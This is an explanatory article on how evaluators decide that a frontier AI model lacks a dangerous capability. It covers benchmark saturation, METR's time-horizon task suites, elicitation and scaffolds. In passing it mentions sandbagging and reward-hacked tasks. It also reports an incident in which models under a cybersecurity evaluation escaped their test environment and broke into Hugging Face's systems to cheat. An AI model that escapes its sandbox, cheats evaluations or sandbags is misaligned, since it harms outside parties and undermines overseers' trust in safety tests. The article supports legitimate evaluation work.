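# Benchmark saturation and judging whether a new AI model lacks a capability of concern

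## What it means to say a model lacks a capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare models or measure what one model can do. Early benchmarks for language models were mostly questions with short answers, but many newer ones consist of whole tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program, training a small model to a given accuracy, or breaking into a practice computer and copying a file from it. Each task comes with an environment (files, a command line, perhaps a network) and a rule for scoring the result. A set of these tasks is called a task suite.

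A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a task, it needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies prompts and tools, carries out each action the model proposes, and returns the result so the model can propose the next one. A model together with its scaffold is an agent. Scores on a task suite therefore measure the agent's performance, and the same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from a Washington think tank, lists prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise as factors that substantially change results.

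Most people use benchmark scores to learn what a model can do, but developers' safety teams also use them to learn what it can't. The conclusion that a model lacks a capability of concern is a rule-out claim. The evidence for it is the model's failures on benchmark tasks, and each new generation of models fails fewer of them. Saturation is the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer provides the information its makers wanted from it.

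### Capability thresholds

Rule-out claims matter because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. These are levels of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a fuller risk assessment. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), one threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior, remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development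 and release.

So the finding that a model lacks a capability is often what allows a developer to release it without the stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, until then, its models' own limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Anthropic settled in its 2025 policy who carries the burden of proof: if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. (Anthropic changed its approach in 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks for a strong overall argument for safety in place of fixed safety levels.)

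### The rule-out argument

Thresholds of this kind are hard to test because nobody can give a model a junior researcher's job for a year and grade the results before release. A simpler, hypothetical threshold of the same type is easier to think about. An agent reaches it if, given an assignment that would take an expert a working week (40 hours), it usually produces an acceptable result without human help.

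Even this is hard to test directly, because finding out how long one task takes a person means paying an expert for a week. The developer instead uses proxy tasks, which are testable tasks that stand in for the capability. Suppose these are software tasks that take experts two to eight hours. Before testing, the developer also sets a pass mark, say half of the tasks, and commits to concluding that any model scoring below it lacks the capability. The argument then runs as follows.

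1. Any agent that could do a week of expert work unaided would complete at least half of these tasks.
2. This model, properly tested, completed a fifth of them.
3. So this model cannot do a week of expert work unaided.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, so any dispute has to be about whether the premises are true.

A similar real case is Anthropic's 2025 policy, which had two thresholds for the automation of AI research. Anthropic considered an easier checkpoint sufficient for ruling out both. The checkpoint was whether the model could autonomously perform a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks.

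Safety researchers call this form of reasoning an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause the harm even with every safeguard removed. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from arguments that existing safeguards would stop a capable system or that a capable system would choose not to do harm. Their worked example starts from the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They look for the easiest ways it could do harm, such as helping a technically minded non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They reason that if the model cannot help with those, it is unlikely to be a serious worry elsewhere. They then test for the capability with proxy tasks, in this case Capture-the-Flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.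 The argument rests on a checkable claim, such as that the model did not score above the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on a suite of vulnerability-finding tasks.

Each substitution requires an assumption. Goemans and colleagues write these assumptions down as "side-claims", such as the claim that the suite and the test conditions represent real-world tasks and conditions. They also attach "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. In the 40-hour example, the premise that any capable agent would pass assumes that a week of expert work draws on the skills that the shorter tasks require, and that software tasks can stand in for expert work in general. An agent that was superb at week-long biology projects but poor at programming would fail the suite despite having the capability.

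*Safety Cases* (2024) lists further premises that a full inability argument needs. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training aimed at those tasks), and the fine-tuning must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has. The model must also keep failing as it learns or as people modify it after release. Finally, the team that identified the dangerous strategies must be about as good at finding them as the users and the AI systems themselves, because proxy tasks can only represent routes to harm that somebody has imagined. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues propose monitoring for novel kinds of cyberattack after release rather than trying to rule them out by testing.

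### Why passing proves much less than failing

Even if every agent with a capability would pass a test, an agent that passes may lack the capability. For example, everyone who can run a marathon can run five kilometres, but most people who can run five kilometres can't run a marathon.

Suppose an agent completes a day-long task without a fatal mistake 80% of the time, comfortably above the pass mark. If a week's work is five such days in a row, and a fatal mistake on any day ruins the week, the agent succeeds 0.8⁵ of the time, or about 33%. Real work is more forgiving in some ways, because people and agents catch some of their mistakes later, and harsher in others, because a long project may need planning that no single day requires. The 40-hour success rate therefore can't be inferred from the eight-hour rate alone.

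The developer has to choose how hard to make the proxy test. Failing an easy proxy is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, since an agent that can't complete two-hour tasks surely can't complete week-long ones. But models pass an easy proxy long before they have the capability, and after that the proxy can't be used to rule it out. A proxy close to the real threshold stays useful for longer, but it costs more to build, and failing it is weaker evidence of inability because a capable agent might fail through bad luck or for some incidental reason.

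Probabilities make the asymmetry more exact. Write *C* for "the model has the capability" and *F* for "the model fails the test". By Bayes' rule,

P(*C* | *F*) = P(*F* | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(*F* | *C*) P(*C*) + P(*F* | not *C*) P(not *C*)].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before testing, the developer puts the chance that the model can do the 40-hour week at 20%. Capable models fail the suite 5% of the time, and incapable ones fail 90% of the time. If the model fails, the estimate drops to about 1.4%, so the suite is good at ruling the capability out. Now suppose that models have improved, and even those without the capability pass 90% of the time, while capable ones still pass 95% of the time. A pass raises the estimate only from 20% to about 21%, so it is almost no evidence that the model is dangerous.

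### How a rule-out fails

The argument fails most plainly when the model passes the test, because there is then no failure to cite. This happened to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, which includes being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. After more testing, it announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had the capability. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination (the chance that a model has seen the test material in training), so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.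 In separate expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

The perfect score on known flaws left OpenAI with no basis for ruling the capability out, but the attacks on unknown flaws were what bore directly on the threshold. For three and a half weeks the company could neither rule out the capability nor confirm it. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic had anticipated such periods, possibly long ones, in which it could not show that a model was close to a threshold but also could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

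Evaluators often have thorough results for an earlier model but need to judge its successor, which may not fail where the earlier model did. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, as High and not Critical, but that finding could not settle Astra's level. Sometimes it is more reasonable to extend a finding from one model to the next. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had concluded that further incremental development of models similar to OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models replicating outside human control. It extended that conclusion to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, judging that no change in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it had access to was critical for those risks. METR also estimated the new model's 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks on which an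 agent is predicted to succeed half the time, at between 75 and 350 minutes. The 40-hour threshold is almost seven times the top of that range, so a moderate error about how far the successor had improved would do little to weaken a conclusion that it lacked the capability.

A model may also fail because it was tested badly. Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model's best performance, and poor elicitation produces low scores that have little to do with ability. For example, the scaffold may mishandle the model's commands, the time limit may be too short, or the model may refuse a hacking task because of its safety training. In the invented numbers above, if poor elicitation made capable models fail half the time, a model that failed the test would still have a 12% chance of having the capability, not 1.4%. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore called for testing models without the safety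 training that could hide an ability, and for considering the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. If that is right, a test result alone can't rule out a capability, because that requires an upper bound on the model's ability. The developer has to argue separately that the two bounds are close together. OpenAI also recognises that a model might sandbag, performing differently under evaluation than it would in real conditions, and better prompts or a longer time limit may not fix that.

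Bad testing can raise a score too. CSIS recounts an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score obtained this way is worthless as a measure of the assigned tasks, though the break-in is itself fairly good evidence of cyber capability. When a developer is trying to rule out a capability, a score that is too low is the more serious error, because it can lead the developer to release a dangerous model without the safeguards its own policy requires. A score that is too high results in some unnecessary caution or another round of tests.

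### Ranking models and bounding them

People call a benchmark saturated when it no longer ranks models or when it no longer bounds their ability from above, and the difference matters for rule-out claims. Suppose the suite of two- to eight-hour tasks has 100 tasks, and two new models complete 97 and 98. A difference of one task is well within the variation from run to run, so the suite no longer shows which model is better. The scores also don't show that either model is incapable of tasks that take a 40-hour week, because there are hardly any failures to use as evidence. The upper bound, which is the highest level of ability still compatible with the results, lies somewhere beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

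A suite can lose its ability to rank models and its ability to rule out a capability at different times, because ranking requires tasks on which the models differ, while ruling out a capability requires tasks that any model with the capability would complete and that the model being judged fails. If two models score 60% and 80%, the suite can rank them, but both exceed the 50% pass mark, so their scores no longer support the claim that either lacks the capability. If ten tasks that take experts 40 hours each were then added, and the models that scored 97% and 98% failed all ten, the suite still couldn't distinguish those two models. Their failures would again be some evidence that they fall below the threshold, though ten tasks is a weak basis for a safety decision.

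An upper bound also depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR (2026) updated its suite of long tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while the estimates for two versions of the much older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. With a threshold of 40 hours, a 55% increase would move a 30-hour estimate past the threshold but leave a two-hour estimate far below it.

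## Building a suite of long autonomous tasks

METR's estimates changed when its tasks changed, so an evaluator's choices in building a suite affect every conclusion later drawn from it. In rough order, the evaluator states the capability, chooses proxy tasks that anyone with the capability could do, builds an environment for each task, writes a scoring rule for it, measures how long skilled people need to complete it, sets a pass mark, and keeps the tasks out of models' training data.

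### From a capability to a list of tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how long a piece of research or software work an agent can finish on its own. They assembled 170 tasks into METR's first suite. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection covering cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, and take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems, each meant to occupy an expert for about eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which take between one and 30 seconds, because models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task that takes a person longer than a minute.

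| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor |

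To support a rule-out, a proxy task should above all be one that anyone with the capability could do. The METR team aimed for realistic HCAST tasks that people with a few years' experience in the field could mostly solve, and they checked that a person had completed every task in the suite at least once. By contrast, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, excludes questions that the best models of the time could answer. This filtering makes a benchmark last longer but weakens a rule-out, because a question that is hard for models may have little to do with the capability of concern.

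The team also made every task solvable by editing text at a command line, and most tasks involve no images. This removes one incidental reason for failure, because a model that programs well can pass even if it reads screenshots badly. But the suite provides almost no evidence about how well a model can do work that people do by looking at a screen.

A long task also has to be hard to split into shorter, independent ones. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of 1,000 one-hour maths problems, which METR counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times because 1,000 people could share them out. METR looks for work that can't easily be divided, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Without this condition, an evaluator could create a "thousand-hour task" just by stringing short ones together.

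A related problem is that some tasks are similar to each other. HCAST groups similar tasks into families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. The 97 HCAST tasks come from only 46 families, so they provide much less independent evidence than 97 unrelated tasks would. Kwa and colleagues therefore weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts as three tasks.

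### Environments and scoring rules

An HCAST task consists of instructions, a scoring function and starter resources, which are usually code, data and documentation. The instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. Human testers and agents get the same instructions and generally the same tools. If only the humans had a debugger, an agent's failure might only show that it needed one.

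The scoring function is a program that gives each attempt a number between 0 and 1. Many tasks allow only a 0 or a 1. For the others, METR sets a success threshold, such as a maximum error for a model that the agent has to train. On HCAST tasks, human testers try to reach the same threshold. On RE-Bench, where METR's testers had to get the best result they could, the threshold is the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

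Converting scores into successes and failures makes different tasks comparable but loses information. Kwa and colleagues note that on hard tasks such as those in RE-Bench, partial progress by early 2025 models usually became a zero. An agent that nearly matched the experts then gets the same score as one that did nothing. This matters when trying to rule out a capability, because a run of near misses would be a warning that the next model may pass.

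Scoring rules are also easy to get wrong. When METR revised the suite for version 1.1, it changed 40% of the original 170 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53 (13 of the updates changed only the estimate of how long the task takes people). According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring function with errors, or a task that was easy to "reward-hack", meaning that an agent could get the score without doing the work. A score understates a model's capability when the task rejects correct solutions, and overstates it when the model cheats.

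The most important effect of automatic scoring, though, is on which tasks get into the suite. A program can check whether code runs 30 times faster with the same output, but it can't easily check whether a research direction was worth pursuing or whether a report would persuade a sceptical colleague. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR acknowledging that automatic scoring constrains the format of solutions and tends to make tasks less open-ended, with less need for sensible value judgements. METR's tasks also involve no other autonomous agents to coordinate or compete with, and few require using a limited resource economically.

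Few of them penalize a single mistake either, partly because of the cost. If one slip in the seventh hour ruins an eight-hour task, the evaluator has paid a tester for a day without getting a completion time.

Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in their suite on 16 features of messy real work, including novelty, limited resources and real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. On HCAST tasks, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. A research paper would have at least 5.8 more features than the average task, so a straight-line extrapolation would lower an agent's success rate by about 47 points. Nobody can check that figure with this suite, because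 it contains no task that messy. But agents' success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and tidier tasks, so messiness seems to delay success more than prevent it.

Using tidy tasks does little to weaken a rule-out as long as models fail them. An agent that can't finish a four-hour job with clear instructions and an exact test of success is unlikely to manage a vague one of the same length. But models pass tidy tasks before they can do the messy work that a threshold describes, so these tasks, like any easy proxy, stop supporting a rule-out before models reach the threshold.

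### Timing skilled people

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, so it times people doing its tasks. These people, called baseliners, are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST tasks, METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It also paid bonuses for finishing, and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR's own employees did the tasks that take only seconds, using a web app that stops timing when the person answers.

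For the first suite, METR used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, except on RE-Bench, where every task counts as eight hours. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If three testers finish in 2, 4 and 16 hours, it is the cube root of 128, or about 5 hours, while the ordinary average is 7.3. The geometric mean reduces the influence of one very slow tester, and it fits a scale on which the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten to 20.

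This calculation leaves out failed attempts, which is a weakness. Suppose two more testers had given up on the same task after 20 hours. Its rated length would still be 5 hours, although three of the five testers spent at least 16 hours on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for failed attempts, and the models' time horizons rose by 28–47%. If that correction is right, METR's usual method understates how capable agents are, which makes it easier to wrongly conclude that a model lacks a capability.

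A different bias makes agents look more capable. METR's testers start each task without background, as a new hire or freelancer would, and METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert would in their normal job. Kwa and colleagues got a rough idea of the difference by giving contractors a small set of jobs from METR's own software projects. The contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, an eight-hour task in the suite would take a maintainer about 27 to 96 minutes.

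The meaning of a capability threshold stated in hours depends on who would be doing the work. If the 40-hour threshold means a week's work by somebody who knows the project, an agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's scale may be well short of it. Treating the two measures as equal would err on the side of caution, since it makes the agent seem closer to the threshold than it is.

Some tasks will have unusually fast testers and others unusually slow ones, so these errors partly average out across a large suite. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals on models' horizons by only 14%. An error in the same direction on every task doesn't average out. If all the times were too high or too low by as much as individual testers typically differ from each other, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 20 hours could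 become 46 or 9.

In the first suite, 21 tasks, all from HCAST, had no usable human completion time. METR's researchers estimated their lengths from similar tasks that testers had completed and from quality-assurance runs, in which somebody works through a task to check it but not under the strict conditions of a baseline. Such estimates can be systematically wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software faults, annotators had estimated how long each repair would take. METR's contractors took longer on the easiest repairs than the annotators had expected, and the gap was larger than on harder repairs.

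Human time may be an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI system, since computers do some things instantly that take people hours. Across METR's first suite, however, models' average success rate correlated strongly with the logarithm of human time (0.91 in absolute terms). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the relationship using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The logarithmic relationship may not hold for tasks of 100 hours, and Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as benchmarks grow to include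 longer tasks.

### The price of longer tasks

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took contractors eight hours or less. By then these tasks were too short for the best models, and the obvious remedy was to add longer ones and time people on them.

Consider what that would cost for 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two successful baselines per task:

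50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 expert hours.

This is more time than METR spent on all attempts at all tasks in its first suite combined. It is 80 working weeks for one person, or about $320,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. This assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only half succeed, as in the first suite's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and failures take as long as successes, the total doubles to 6,400 hours.

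Two baselines per task also give only a rough estimate. If testers' times typically differ from the true average by a factor of 2.3, the geometric mean of two times will typically be off by a factor of about 1.8. A task that METR rated at 32 hours might actually take 18 or 58 hours. Halving this error (on a logarithmic scale) would require eight baselines per task, or 12,800 hours before counting failures. An evaluator might reasonably spend the money on more tasks with rougher times instead, particularly since random errors partly cancel across a suite.

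Version 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, shows the same trade-off. METR removed 15 tasks and added 73 from HCAST that had not been in the first suite but had since passed its quality checks, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five. METR estimated the times of the other 26, as it pointed out itself. It also acknowledged that it had updated its pool of tasks without a rigid selection rule, and it attributes the slight shift in difficulty to this.

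The suite's scale is therefore least certain for the longest tasks, which are the ones needed to rule out a capability in strong models. Writing from inside METR, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there were far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the long ones more often had "guesstimated" human times. As a result, estimates for the newest models were much noisier than in 2025.

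In November 2026 METR published version 2 of the suite. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it added more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers difficulty estimation alongside baselining. Given the arithmetic above, it is hard to see how METR could have rated much longer tasks without estimating. But an estimated length is partly a judgement about work that nobody has timed from start to finish. If the estimates for 100-hour tasks are twice the true times, a model that completes half of them has a horizon of about 50 hours rather than 100, and the suite alone won't reveal the mistake.

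Version 2 also includes tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the results. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's. Tasks like these are closer to what researchers do, but someone qualified has to read every attempt, and two qualified readers may disagree about it.

### Long tasks that a computer can check

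Agents had already done some very long jobs by early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* mentions a web browser, a C compiler and the porting of a very large game, all of which would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons would have suggested. These jobs have very clear specifications. The compiler has to translate programs in an already defined language, and the ported game has to behave like the original.

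Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used this idea for a benchmark called MirrorCode. The agent must write a program that reproduces the behaviour of an existing one, and a computer checks the copy by comparing its output with the original's. This deals with two of the difficulties in making long tasks. The evaluator doesn't need to write a detailed specification, because the existing program defines the correct output for any input. The evaluator can also make the task longer by choosing a larger program, from a small utility to something that took a team years to write.

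However, it doesn't measure how long the task takes a person. Timing people on a three-month rebuild would be even more expensive than the 32-hour baselines, so the evaluator has to estimate the time from the program's size and complexity. The original team's working time is a poor substitute because that team also had to decide what the program should do.

Rebuilding a program is also among the tidiest kinds of long task. If the agent can run the original, it can check its progress after every change, and it never has to question whether the goal is right. Some programs would also fail METR's test for a single long task. A program made up of 40 independent commands is closer to 40 short rebuilds, which 40 agents could do in parallel. A program whose parts depend heavily on each other is a better choice.

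Rebuilding tasks are therefore better for ruling out a capability than for establishing it. If an agent with an exact reference to copy can't produce a program that would take a month to write, it probably can't produce one from a vague request. An agent that succeeds has shown that it can sustain work on a large technical project, which is a significant ability, but it hasn't had to plan the project or choose what to build.

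### Fixing the pass mark

METR fits a curve to each agent's results on a suite and reports a time horizon. It doesn't set a pass mark, so others have to decide how many hours would be worrying. A developer with a safety policy has to decide this before it sees a new model's score, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a mark just above that score.

Anthropic built its own tasks for this purpose. The threshold in question, full automation of a junior researcher's job, is called AI R&D-4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the tests it ran on the model, names six tasks in its main AI research suite:

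- making kernels faster (kernels are the small programs that do the heavy computation in machine learning)
- forecasting time series, which are measurements taken over time
- reinforcement learning on a text-based problem, which means training a model by trial and error
- training a language model
- reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot
- writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language

Anthropic also used a second internal suite and a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a generally less capable model released the same month, covers the same six tasks, so readers can compare the two models directly.

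The pass mark on such a task is a speed-up or score that Anthropic ties to a number of expert hours. To use invented numbers for the kernel task, suppose an expert can make the code five times faster in an hour, 40 times faster in a day and 100 times faster in a week. To test whether a model can do a day's work, the developer sets the mark at 40. A model that reaches only 15 has done more than an hour's worth of expert optimisation but less than a day's. The developer fixes the time and asks how far an expert would get, much as METR does with RE-Bench, although METR mostly fixes a target and measures how long people take to reach it.

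Keeping the detailed score lets a developer see when a model is approaching the mark. If a task has no maximum speed-up, the score can also distinguish between two models that have both passed the mark.

But the conversion into hours is based on how an expert would reach the result, and an agent may reach it differently. A person might need a week to get a hundredfold speed-up because each idea takes half a day to program and test. An agent that writes code in minutes can try hundreds of variants and keep the fastest. It would match the expert's result without the planning and sustained judgement that a week of research usually requires. Anthropic similarly says that AI R&D-4 requires "robust, long-horizon competence", not just the ability to do most of the short tasks an entry-level researcher can do.

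Scores of this type can also depend heavily on the scaffold. On the kernel task, Claude Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. If a pass mark lies between two such scores, whether the model passes depends on the scaffold. Anyone who sets a pass mark in expert hours therefore also has to state how the model will be run.

The main suite has only six tasks, so the result depends heavily on each pass mark. All six involve programming or machine learning, which suits a threshold about AI research. None obviously tests the less tidy parts of a junior researcher's job, such as deciding with colleagues which experiment to run next. Adding such tasks would make the suite a closer match for the threshold, but Anthropic would then need human judges as well as experts' time.

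### Keeping the tasks private

To limit contamination, METR publishes only a small subset of its HCAST tasks. When it tests an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, it looks for a computing provider that will not keep the data.

Developers and evaluators can also fit an agent to a suite without leaking anything, by adjusting the agent's prompts and tools until its score goes up. METR makes these adjustments on a small development set and then runs the agent on a separate, larger test set. For the tasks that take seconds, METR's staff wrote every question before seeing any model's answers.

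Rebuilding tasks are harder to keep private, because the program the agent has to copy is usually already in use and its source code may well be public. An evaluator can pick obscure programs or require a different programming language, but can't remove code that was already in a model's training data.

Leaked tasks are more likely to cause a false alarm than false reassurance. But once a long task has leaked, evaluators can no longer tell whether a model solved it from memory or through ability, and replacing it means paying to build another task and time humans on it.

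Because most of the tasks are secret, outsiders can't inspect them. METR itself found the faults it corrected in version 1.1, and a wider group of readers might have found some of them sooner. When a developer relies on a private suite to decide whether to release a model, the public also has to trust tasks it can't see. Giving outside reviewers confidential access would help, though each additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely.

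## Running the agent so that a failure counts as evidence

A failed attempt is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model had a fair chance of succeeding. Evaluators can't remove every problem with a test, so they also need to know whether each remaining problem raises or lowers the score.

### METR's procedure

METR first gets access to the model and learns how it behaves. For an unreleased model, this includes debugging anything new in the developer's interface. METR's staff then run the model on the small development set to choose a scaffold and fix problems that make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to ability. The possible scaffolds include developers' own coding products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and simple general designs such as ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

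Next, METR runs the agent six times on every task in the separate test set, about 1,000 runs in total. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Afterwards, METR checks whether the token limit was high enough and looks for cheating. Keyword searches and language models flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores. The runs should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need fixing, so the process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

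Repeated runs matter because many failures are partly bad luck. An agent with a one-in-three chance of completing a task fails a single attempt 67% of the time, but it fails six attempts in a row only about 9% of the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Six runs are still too few to detect rare successes. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail all six attempts 53% of the time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, failed all 16 attempts at a simple hacking exercise when OpenAI first tested it, but succeeded in one of 30 later attempts. If its true success rate was one in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing the original 16. An attacker who can easily retry may need only one success, so for that kind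 of threat the number of attempts should be closer to the number an attacker could make.

Anthropic makes more generous choices. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research, it ran 30 trials of every evaluation and mostly reported the best score. It also tested several versions of the model from different points in training, some without safety training, and counted all their scores in its assessment. This makes Anthropic less likely to miss an ability, but its best-of-30 scores aren't comparable with METR's success rates.

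All this checking has to fit into the time before a release. METR had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Eight days in, it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Most of the published results come from tests run after the warning, but this schedule leaves little time to read failed runs.

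### Scaffolds and budgets

Weak elicitation lowers scores, sometimes by a lot. On the kernel task, Opus 4.6's best result was a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. The model therefore appeared capable of slightly less than a day's work or more than a week's, depending on the scaffold. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were limiting the model's performance.

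Suppose Anthropic had tested an earlier model only with the standard scaffold. The score would be a lower bound on what the model could do. The experimental scaffold multiplied Opus 4.6's best result by about 2.25. If it did the same for the earlier model, any standard score above about 133 would become a score above 300. A model that scored 140 with the standard scaffold, well short of a day's work, might therefore have been capable of a week's work on this task.

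The multiplier might not apply to the earlier model. A weaker model may make poorer use of an elaborate scaffold, and the ratio of two best results depends partly on luck. Running the earlier model again in the new scaffold would test this. Without that run, comparing its old score with a successor's new one can't separate progress in models from progress in scaffolds.

Using the developer's own product doesn't guarantee good elicitation either. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the Codex scaffold, it estimated a time horizon of under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. METR suspects that Codex is designed for slightly different ways of working. An evaluator who used only Codex would have greatly underestimated the model's capability.

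A small token budget also lowers the score, but evaluators can check for this by plotting performance against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the limit caused some of the failures. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its previous evaluations, and found only a modest benefit beyond five million. More tokens would probably not have helped much in that scaffold, although a different scaffold might have used them better. Extra time can even do harm. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes kept going after it had a working solution and introduced bugs.

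Some models also stop early or keep their work short. In the hacking exercise that ChatGPT agent solved once in 30 attempts, the full GPT-5 reasoning model never succeeded without hints, while the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini succeeded twice. OpenAI thinks this is likely because the models construct solutions differently, with the larger one typically stopping sooner. If so, its failures were weak evidence that it lacked the skill. When a smaller model beats a larger one from the same family, evaluators should suspect the elicitation before concluding anything about ability.

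### Faulty tasks

Tasks that are impossible or that reject correct answers also lower the score. METR read many of the runs that an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed, and identified seven problematic tasks. The faults included ambiguous instructions and assumptions that the agent could do things its setup didn't allow. Leaving out those seven tasks raised the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it investigated only failures. That bias raises the estimate, which is the safer error when ruling out a capability. GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28% without the seven tasks, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

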